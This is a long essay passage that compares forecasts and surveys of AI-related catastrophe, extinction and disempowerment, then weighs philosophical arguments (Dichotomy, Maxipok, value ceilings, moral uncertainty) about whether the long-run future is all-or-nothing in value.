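Forecasters rarely give separate probabilities for the middle outcomes. They more often give a single "probability of doom", or p(doom), and they disagree about what counts as doom. Some count only the death of everyone, while others include an AI takeover that leaves people alive, a permanent dictatorship, or any civilisation-scale disaster.

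Well-known estimates often don't specify how bad an outcome must be to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Either description could fit extinction, a tyranny or a disaster from which people recover.

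### One set of beliefs, several answers

Suppose a forecaster divides the possible futures into outcomes that do not overlap.

| Outcome | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 10% |
| AI takes over and people survive | 12% |
| People gradually and permanently lose their influence | 8% |
| A small group rules permanently | 10% |
| Some other permanent and drastic failure | 5% |
| A disaster from which civilisation recovers | 10% |
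| None of these | 45% |

She puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 per cent, and the chance of extinction or AI takeover at 22 per cent. Her estimate for extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity is 30 per cent, or 40 per cent if she counts rule by a few people as disempowerment. Her estimate for any permanent and drastic loss is 45 per cent.

A second forecaster might think that extinction is the only serious danger and answer 10 per cent to every question. The two forecasters would seem to agree about extinction, although the first thinks a permanent disaster is more than four times as likely.

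### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers had published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results from 2,704 answers.

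| Long-run effect | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

On average, the researchers gave an 18 per cent chance to a result that was bad overall, twice the chance they gave to an extremely bad one. The middle outcomes could fall under almost any of the five headings, so 18 per cent is not an estimate of their likelihood. A permanent tyranny might be extremely bad, a disaster followed by full recovery might be neutral in the long run, and comfortable dependence on AI might seem good to someone who cares little about self-government.

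Each researcher also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability that AI advances would cause this was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. With a limit of 100 years, the median was again 5 per cent and the mean was 14.4 per cent. When the question gave humans' inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 19.4 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so it should not be more likely than all the ways combined. No individual gave inconsistent answers, since each answered only one question, but mentioning loss of control seems to have raised the estimates.

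The researchers' average estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was also well above their 9 per cent for extremely bad outcomes. Some may not consider disempowerment extremely bad, or the 9 per cent may be lower because they had to divide 100 per cent among five options. None of the questions covers disempowerment separately from death.

The survey also asked how much concern several specific middle outcomes deserved over the next 30 years, but not how likely they were. Of 1,345 researchers, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Fewer expressed extreme concern about automation leaving most people economically powerless, or about AI systems with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that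 the answers do not show whether a scenario caused concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous.

These answers are now three years old. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20 to 10 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the median for extremely bad ones stayed at 5 per cent. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as coming soon. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, people have bet on whether the next survey's median for extremely bad outcomes will be above 5 per cent.

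The combined question about extinction and disempowerment is still in use. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered it. The models learned from text that includes people's guesses about AI risk, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### What Christiano's 46 per cent contains

In 2023 Paul Christiano estimated a 22 per cent probability of AI takeover. He also estimated a 46 per cent probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete.

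| Part of the total | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build later | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The last two parts make up the gap of 24 percentage points between takeover and the total. Christiano's examples of other ways to ruin the future include people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. These resemble degraded collective judgement and entrenched rule, but he did not divide the 15 points among them.

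Christiano also estimated an 11 per cent chance of a takeover that kills most people within the same ten years, which is half of his 22 per cent for takeover overall. This is close to Greenblatt's later guess that a takeover would kill about half of humanity in expectation. Christiano gave another 9 per cent to most people dying from other causes, which brings the chance that most people die to 20 per cent. The remaining 26 points of his 46 per cent total are for permanently worse futures in which most people survive the first decade.

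The 9 points for deaths from other causes are hard to classify. Christiano defined them as the deaths of most people but counted them as extinction when he calculated the total, and he later conceded that he had been imprecise. If the survivors of a war could rebuild, the catastrophe would be recoverable and would not belong in a total for irreversible ones.

Christiano warned that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another, and that only his 15 per cent estimate for takeover by human-built systems was related to his work. He had therefore put the least thought into his figures for the other middle outcomes. One commenter gave otherwise similar estimates but thought permanent failure without a takeover was less likely, because he believed the world was robust enough that derailing it would take active effort.

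The estimate of about 23 per cent for rule by fewer than 25 people cannot be included in Christiano's total because it applies only if superintelligence arrives and obeys the people controlling it.

### AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked people who were due to attend, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent. Nine people gave 70 per cent or more.

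The attendees' comments show that they meant different things by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's remained. A third would exclude a deliberate handover to successors who kept many human values. Attendees who expected the same future, with AI in charge and human values intact, could therefore give different estimates.

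The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

- Human takeover using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it.
- Making the future better if humanity survives scored +0.51.
- Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

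Fifty-eight attendees each chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research. According to the organisers, attendees broadly agreed in their memos for the meeting that risks from aligned AI, such as concentrated power and authoritarian lock-in, might matter as much as misalignment and get far too little attention.

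People can want more work on human takeover without thinking it more likely than AI takeover. One respondent focused mainly on which problems seemed most neglected, and a small field can deserve more money even if the danger it studies is less likely. The question was also ambiguous, as a critic pointed out. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another, while others may have wanted more work on every problem.

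The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, recommended memos about human takeover, and then presented the survey as agreement among the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that the group leaned towards one set of views, but replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The survey is good evidence of what one influential network wants to fund, but much weaker evidence of how likely any outcome is.

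### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

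| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of this size could end in recovery, permanent collapse or extinction. Subtracting an estimate of extinction from the probability of catastrophe would not reliably show how likely a survivable one is, because the available estimates are not comparable. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Different people made those forecasts, four years before the panel's, and they did not assume rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, an early report on the panel, gives the experts' average probability of rapid progress by 2030 as 23 per cent, though a commenter argues that this misreads their answers.

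The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, according to the index it used. The median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight will join them if AI progress is rapid. This is one of the few forecasts about concentrated power that can be clearly checked against events. However, it concerns ordinary authoritarian governments, which citizens have often overthrown, and the other six countries might remain democracies.

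Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of experts expect AI to improve Americans' ability to make difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of the public. About two-thirds of both groups expect people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. The panel was not asked whether a society could still catch its shared errors, and better individual decisions would not guarantee that it could. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, also from the institute, describes another mixed future, in which people live longer and become wealthier without a matching gain in happiness.

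Another expert study gives much higher figures for a shorter period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous reasons and letting them revise their answers. The experts gave an 18 per cent chance that the centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations took no further measures against AI risks, and an 11 per cent chance if they took practical, cost-effective measures. They gave a 12.8 per cent chance that false or misleading information would cause such harm without further measures.

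These numbers depend on a low threshold for catastrophe. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of civilisation, such as "authoritarian lock-in". An expert who expected AI monopolies to cost consumers more than $100 billion and one who expected a permanent world dictatorship could both have raised the 18 per cent figure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may be comparable to death tolls far above a million.

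Two forecasting sites have asked which of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds will come about. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is based on predictions from 230 forecasters, and Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is based on bets with play money.

| World | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: AI disappoints | 11.8% | 10% |
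| Futurama: civilisation continues, mostly for the better | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia: civilisation continues, with great harm | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia: AIs rule benevolently | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse: AI causes extinction or something similar | 16.5% | 7% |

Both groups consider AI-Dystopia more likely than Paperclipalypse, but one group's estimate for AI-Dystopia is almost three times the other's. Metaculus later put AI-Dystopia at 26.3 per cent, based on 245 forecasters. Metaculus plans to settle its question in 2050, whereas Manifold's moderators are to settle theirs in 2150 by their own judgment, so few people betting there can expect to be paid. The other middle outcomes are spread across the table's categories. For example, a comfortable life under an AI that nobody can remove falls under Singularia.

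### How far to trust the numbers

Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard were asked nearly the same question about extinction or severe disempowerment as researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with the researchers' 16.2 per cent. The gap may partly reflect that the audience had chosen to attend, that the question was worded slightly differently, and that it was asked more than two years later.

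The researcher survey is less open to this objection. Only 15 per cent of those contacted took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and AI Impacts found the same 5 per cent median among researchers who had thought little about the effects of superhuman AI. The result therefore probably wasn't produced by researchers who were already very worried about AI, but many respondents had hardly considered the subject.

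Wording can affect estimates even more than selection does. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some rare events. Experts may be less suggestible, but wording seems to affect them too, since the surveyed researchers gave higher estimates when a question mentioned loss of control.

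Nobody has a track record of predicting permanent outcomes for humanity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, but accurate one-year forecasts of software performance are weak evidence about whether they are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly points out that experts know AI systems well but have no track record of predicting general AI. Forecasts of the middle outcomes will take the longest to check, because people could lose control and still not know for generations whether the loss was permanent.

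Comparing answers from the same people avoids some of these problems. Christiano considered permanent failures that most people initially survive more likely than mass death, and users of both forecasting sites rated dystopia as more likely than extinction. These comparisons support taking survivable outcomes seriously, but they all come from people with an unusual interest in AI, and none gives a reliable probability for a particular middle outcome.

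Adding estimates from different studies, or even from the same one, does not give a valid total, because the risks can overlap. The five most severe risks in Saeri and colleagues' study have probabilities of 21.5, 21, 18, 16.6 and 12.8 per cent, which add up to 89.9 per cent. But a race between AI developers might produce dangerous systems that somebody uses in a cyberattack, and the sum would count that one disaster three times. The chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5 per cent, if the risks overlapped as much as possible, to 89.9 per cent, if they never coincided. The experts did not estimate how often they would coincide.

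## Whether the long-run future is all or nothing in value

Over millions of years, nearly every possible future might turn out to be worth about as much as either extinction or the best that people could achieve. If so, a middle outcome would make little difference to someone who takes a very long view, even if it were quite likely. A permanent dictatorship would be worth about as much as extinction, and a collapse followed by full recovery would be worth about as much as success.

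### From Dichotomy to Maxipok

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, says that people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He had earlier written that utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

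In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but objected that many actions besides reducing existential risk may affect it. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He accepted that the concept would be less useful if futures varied continuously between the two.

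In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi turn this remark into a precise version of Dichotomy, which concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. If they have stated it correctly, nothing people do can make it likely that this difference will fall between the two clusters.

They also define Maxipok precisely. In the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible improvement might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest improvement possible from reducing existential risk alone.

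Dichotomy leads to Maxipok only with two further assumptions. People must be able to meaningfully change the probability of the bad cluster, and the differences in value within each cluster must be tiny compared with the gap between them. Suppose that bad futures score between 0 and 0.001, good ones score between 0.999 and 1, and a good one has an 80 per cent chance. Making every good future as good as possible would add at most 0.0008 to expected value. Cutting the chance of a bad future by one percentage point would add about 0.01, more than ten times as much. But if good futures scored anywhere from 0.9 to 1, improving them could add up to 0.08, which is more than the one-point cut would add.

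Dichotomy, the view that the long-run future is all or nothing in value, looks false at first sight because a permanent world dictator might want to create the best possible society, the worst, or anything in between. Dichotomy could still be true if good societies tend to become the best ones, if value has an upper limit that any decent society comes close to, or if only the very best uses of resources are worth much.

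### Whether good societies become the best ones

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes or is pulled in by gravity. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might likewise go on to achieve 90 per cent, perhaps because its members would work out what is right and act on it.

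People's moral views have already converged to some extent. Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) acknowledges that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, and that much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy over the past few centuries. AI advisers could increase this agreement by correcting the factual mistakes and bad reasoning behind many moral disagreements.

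But health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them may not last once everyone has plenty. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support better hospitals today. If they could redesign minds, the first might create beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider a waste. Some present agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

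Moral progress has often depended on mistreated groups protesting. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot protest, and designers could create digital minds that never complain. It is also hard to tell how much moral progress there has been, because people today judge the past by values that the past produced.

Forethought's main argument against convergence applies whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, most people may find them alien, and may ignore them or avoid learning them. If they don't, nothing leads people who start from different values to the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has ever had.

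The dilemma gives good reason to doubt that everyone will converge, but it is less convincing when applied to people who want to do whatever is right and are unsure what that is. They could treat one another's conclusions as evidence, which would tend to bring their views together. However, few powerful people seem to be like this. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are mistaken. People could use superintelligent advisers in the same way.

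### Whether wealth would make people generous

Great wealth might lead people to do good even if they care about it only slightly. The argument assumes that people have quasilinear preferences, which have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what a person spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral causes. Each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less to f than the one before, while each dollar for moral causes adds about the same amount to g.

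Suppose a woman gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on herself, and a millionth of a unit from each dollar she gives away. The next dollar she spends on herself adds about 1/x units, so she spends the first $1 million on herself and gives away the rest. She would give away half of a $2 million fortune and 99.9 per cent of a $1 billion one. People in an economy run by advanced AI might be millions of times richer than people today, so on this argument almost everyone would give away nearly everything.

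The argument shows that most resources would go to the preferences that are hardest to satisfy, which need not be moral. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone might want to live as long as possible, or collect galaxies as a hobby. Competition for status has a similar effect. One person who wants to be the richest in the world stops needing more money once she is, but if everyone wants to be the richest, no amount of money can satisfy them all. People with moral aims may also be wrong about what is good, and might cover planets with temples to their god.

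Giving by today's billionaires is some evidence that wealth alone does not make people generous. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. The evidence is weak because some may plan to give more later, and all of them are poor compared with the people the argument describes.

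Altruists might also come to own more of the world because they are more patient. Someone who cares about future generations has a reason to save and invest, while others spend. This could take centuries, though, and the most important decisions may come sooner. People can also be patient in pursuing selfish or mistaken aims.

### Whether a decent future is already close to the best

Even without convergence, Dichotomy might be true because value has a ceiling. On one such view, the value of a world is

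V = f(total well-being),

where f always rises but never passes an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, almost any civilisation that survives and does reasonably well will come close to it, so futures will be worth either very little or nearly the maximum.

A thought experiment about a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people makes this view attractive. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill compares a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If value is proportional to the number of happy people, the gamble has twice the expected value of the guarantee. MacAskill finds it hard to accept that anyone should prefer the gamble.

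A ceiling avoids this result. Suppose f is the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises steeply and then flattens just below 1, and total well-being in the utopia is 1.5 units. The utopia then scores about 0.91. A utopia 20 times larger scores almost exactly 1, so the gamble is worth only 0.1.

But the argument works only if the ceiling is in a narrow range. If it is too high, a common-sense utopia will fall far short of it. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, people have little to gain by protecting the distant future.

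A ceiling on the value of the whole universe also makes the value of an action depend on events far away in space or time. Whether it is worth saving a life today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live on distant planets. If the universe contains vast numbers of other beings, humanity can change total wellbeing only slightly, and any smooth curve relating wellbeing to value is almost straight over a small enough range. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people who accept such a ceiling should usually act almost as if there were none.

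Someone could instead put a ceiling on the value of the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. This avoids the problem, but it can favour an option even when an alternative has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall value and a better chance of reaching some.

Suffering is another problem for the argument. As the infernotopia case suggests, it is hard to believe there is a limit to how bad a future can be. If goodness has a limit but badness does not, the values of possible futures spread out below zero instead of forming two clusters, and the best thing to do might be to make a terrible future less terrible.

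A tiny chance of the worst future could then outweigh a near-certainty of the best and make human survival bad in expectation. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia around just one star comes close to the limit on value, survival would be bad in expectation if the chance of suffering filling all those systems were more than about one in 10²². Someone who accepted this reasoning might prefer extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

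The universe could be filled with beings who suffer so badly that they would end their lives if they could. Digital minds might have no way to do so, and someone might create suffering on purpose to carry out a threat. Putting the chance of such a future below one in 10²² would take extraordinary confidence.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show in *No Easy Eutopia* that the way a theory combines good and bad things also matters. Suppose that people settle 10²² star systems, and all are wonderful except one, which is full of suffering. Suppose also that one good system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit on value, and one bad system to get halfway to a lower limit of the same size. If the theory counts goods and bads separately, the wonderful systems bring the score close to the maximum of 1, the bad one takes off 0.5, and the future scores only about 0.5.

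If a theory subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, the one bad system hardly matters. But suppose a future contains a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by a much larger number of happy galaxies. The theory implies that this future is worth no more than extinction, and that adding a single common-sense utopia would make it a great success. Few people would think such a small change could matter so much.

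A few theories, then, imply that any decent future is close to the best, but each has serious drawbacks. People who refuse to gamble with common-sense utopia may still be right. Their intuition supports a ceiling on value more strongly than it supports the particular kind of ceiling that Dichotomy needs.

### Whether the best uses of resources far exceed the rest

MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for a hypothetical substance or arrangement of matter that produces more value per unit of resources than anything else. If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than other likely uses of resources, a civilisation that fills space with it achieves vastly more value than one that does anything else. Possible futures would then fall into two clusters by value, even if societies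 never converged and value had no limit.

MacAskill and Assadi set a demanding test for this claim. Their test ranks the likely uses of resources, excluding harmful ones, by the value they produce per unit. Roughly, the claim is true if the average use outside the top group produces less than a thousandth as much value as the average use inside it.

The claim that the long-run future is all or nothing in value has to be judged by the things future people are likely to make, not by all possible arrangements of matter. Nearly all possible arrangements are worthless, but nearly all of them also fail to be cars, and General Motors still makes cars reliably because it is trying to.

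Some people report experiences far better than anything else in their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described seconds of bliss during epilepsy as worth ten years of life. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second. These reports suggest that the value of experiences has a heavy tail, with a few extreme cases far above the rest. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either writer would have made such a trade, and the factor of two in the survey is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

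Research on perception gives some evidence the other way. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus (the Weber–Fechner law). If pleasure works like this, raising a stimulus from 10 units to 1,000 would only triple the pleasure. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, though, since the logarithm might apply within each kind of pleasure while some kinds are much better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and holding one baby may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

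People can also test their intuitions by choosing between a guarantee and a gamble. The guarantee is ten years of life that are always as good as the best moments they have had. The gamble is a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years no better than being unconscious. A risk-neutral person should take the gamble if they think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than their own best moments. MacAskill and Assadi expect most people to prefer the guarantee or to be unsure.

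That may only show how little people can imagine. Natural selection favored terrible pain more strongly than rapturous joy, because an animal can lose its life in seconds but cannot gain anything comparable so quickly. Minds designed for happiness might feel much greater joy. The question is even harder if beauty or friendship matters for its own sake, because nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

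MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, while *No Easy Eutopia* treats a heavy tail as likely. These positions conflict less than they seem to. If typical uses of resources are a third as good as the best, a typical future misses most of the achievable value but is still worth far more than extinction. The best future can therefore be a narrow target even if Dichotomy is false.

### How a free and prosperous society could miss most of what is possible

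*No Easy Eutopia* questions the idea that people will achieve most of the value possible if they survive, become rich and are free to live as they like. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future. They argue that few futures will be mostly great unless somebody deliberately works towards the best outcome.

People have often lived with grave wrongs that seemed normal to them, such as slavery and the subjugation of women. Most moral outlooks imply that we still do. An opponent of abortion would point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and someone who cares about animals would point to the tens of billions living in misery on farms. Technology has made the world richer without removing these wrongs, and has made some of them worse.

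A common-sense utopia could contain equally serious mistakes that its citizens never noticed.

- Population: if every additional happy life makes the world better, a small society of very happy people may miss almost everything. On other theories, a huge population with modest lives would be the failure.
- Digital minds: people might own them as they own software and leave them much worse off than they could be. If people instead gave them full voting rights, digital minds could soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a great loss if human values have special importance.
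- Well-being: a future full of blissful machines is close to ideal if only pleasure matters, and close to worthless if a good life also needs knowledge, friendship and freedom.
- Space: whoever arrived first might claim most of it, or everyone might get an equal share that many people would waste. Some environmentalists would think it wrong to settle it at all.

There is often no safe choice that is acceptable under every reasonable moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the future's value may be like a product of several factors, so that one very low score makes the total very low. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

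In the simplest model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The expected value is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, that is about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034.

With five factors, about 92 per cent of futures in this model score below 0.1, about 8 per cent score between 0.1 and 0.9, and almost none score higher, so the futures don't form two clusters. The 8 per cent in the middle account for nearly half of the total expected value.

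The model leaves out futures worse than extinction. It also assumes that the five factors are independent, although a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also make good decisions about space. If the factors always had the same score, the expected value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03. Multiplying the factors is another strong assumption, since many people would say that a happy society with little diversity had lost something important, but not nearly everything. If the factors were averaged instead, the expected value would be 0.5.

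Taken too far, the model also weakens the case for improving futures that people survive. If there were 100 factors, perfecting one would only double an expected value that was almost zero. Most of the expected value would then come from the chance that the model is wrong and future societies reliably get things right, which is a reason to make sure people survive. The case for improving the future is stronger if only a few factors matter, or if one change could improve many of them at once.

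Another objection appeals to common sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, on their view, one should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. Some people will conclude that the view must be wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people tend to overrate goals that are just within reach. Someone who thinks a promotion would make life nearly perfect usually wants new things after getting it, and a society that reached its utopia might do the same. But people's tendency to want more does not show that what they have is worth little.

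Reaching a narrow target can still be likely if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. How much of the possible value people achieve therefore depends on how many of them aim at it and how much those people control.

### Dividing the universe between different groups

Several groups might each control part of space and use it as they liked. If those who wanted to create as much value as possible held 30 per cent of the galaxies and the rest produced almost nothing of value, the future would achieve about 30 per cent of the possible value. This could happen even if valorium were a million times better than anything else. MacAskill and Assadi consider this possibility a general reason to reject Dichotomy, because the share of galaxies held by those who wanted to maximise value could be anywhere from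 zero to 100 per cent, and people might be able to change it.

Dividing space among very many groups could have the opposite effect. With thousands of independent territories, good and bad ones would average out, and most futures in which people survived would be worth about the same. Preventing extinction might then be the main way to affect the total. But the average would still depend on which values were common when people divided up space. If the share of groups with good values rose from 10 to 11 per cent, the value of the future would rise by about a tenth.

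If people disagree about what is valuable, trade could bring the future closer to the best possible one. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia near home, and a minority wants to create as much well-being as possible anywhere. The majority could keep the Milky Way while the minority took the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups that disagree about what makes life good might also share resources. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could together create beings who have both.

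Trade works less well between groups that each want as much of the universe as possible for one exact purpose. For example, two religions that want every galaxy for different gods have little to offer each other. Threats could also undo the gains from trade. Someone indifferent to animals might threaten to torture them unless a person who cared about animals gave up resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the universe.

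MacAskill once thought that a future in which people survive would achieve less than 1 per cent of the possible value in expectation. After studying convergence and trade, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent, according to Forethought. This estimate is an average, so it does not determine how value is distributed across possible futures. A 10 per cent chance of a perfect future and a 90 per cent chance of a worthless one would give the same average as a future certain to achieve 10 per cent of the possible value.

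### How moral uncertainty affects the argument

Someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect the value of futures to be spread out. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that every future scores either 0 or 1, and a 50% chance that futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of her overall probability is then spread across the whole range, so she cannot dismiss intermediate scores.

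Defenders of Dichotomy can reply that some theories should count for more because more is at stake if they are true. Suppose two theories agree about the value of an ordinary use of resources, but the best use is ten times as good according to the first theory and 1,000 times as good according to the second. If someone gives the second theory a 10 per cent chance and the first 90 per cent, most of the expected value comes from the second, because 10 per cent of 1,000 is 100 and 90 per cent of ten is nine. She should therefore act much as if the second theory, and with it Dichotomy, were true.

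MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point, because there could be further theories on which the best use is 100,000 times or ten billion times as good as an ordinary one.

| How much better the best use is | Probability of the theory | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 times | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 billion times | 0.09% | 9 million |

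In this example, each theory is only a tenth as likely as the one before but contributes far more. The least likely theory therefore determines the result, and adding a more extreme theory would change it. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many consider it a sign of an error.

The result also depends on assuming that the theories agree about the value of ordinary uses of resources. If they agree about the value of the best possible future instead, the more extreme theories no longer have higher stakes. There is no generally accepted way of comparing value across theories. Fanaticism is a good reason not to defend Dichotomy in this way, but it is also a problem for anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous values, including many people who want to improve the long-run future by other means.

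### Whether only catastrophes have lasting effects

Maxipok might be right even if Dichotomy is false, because everything except an existential catastrophe might eventually stop mattering. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism. If it is right, the effects of world wars, global dictatorships and changes in values will all fade given enough time.

They reply that persistence scepticism supports a different rule. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, people should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives, whether or not humans do. This rule gives them little reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI systems could continue civilisation even if every human died. But most people who follow Maxipok regard preventing a takeover as one of their main tasks.

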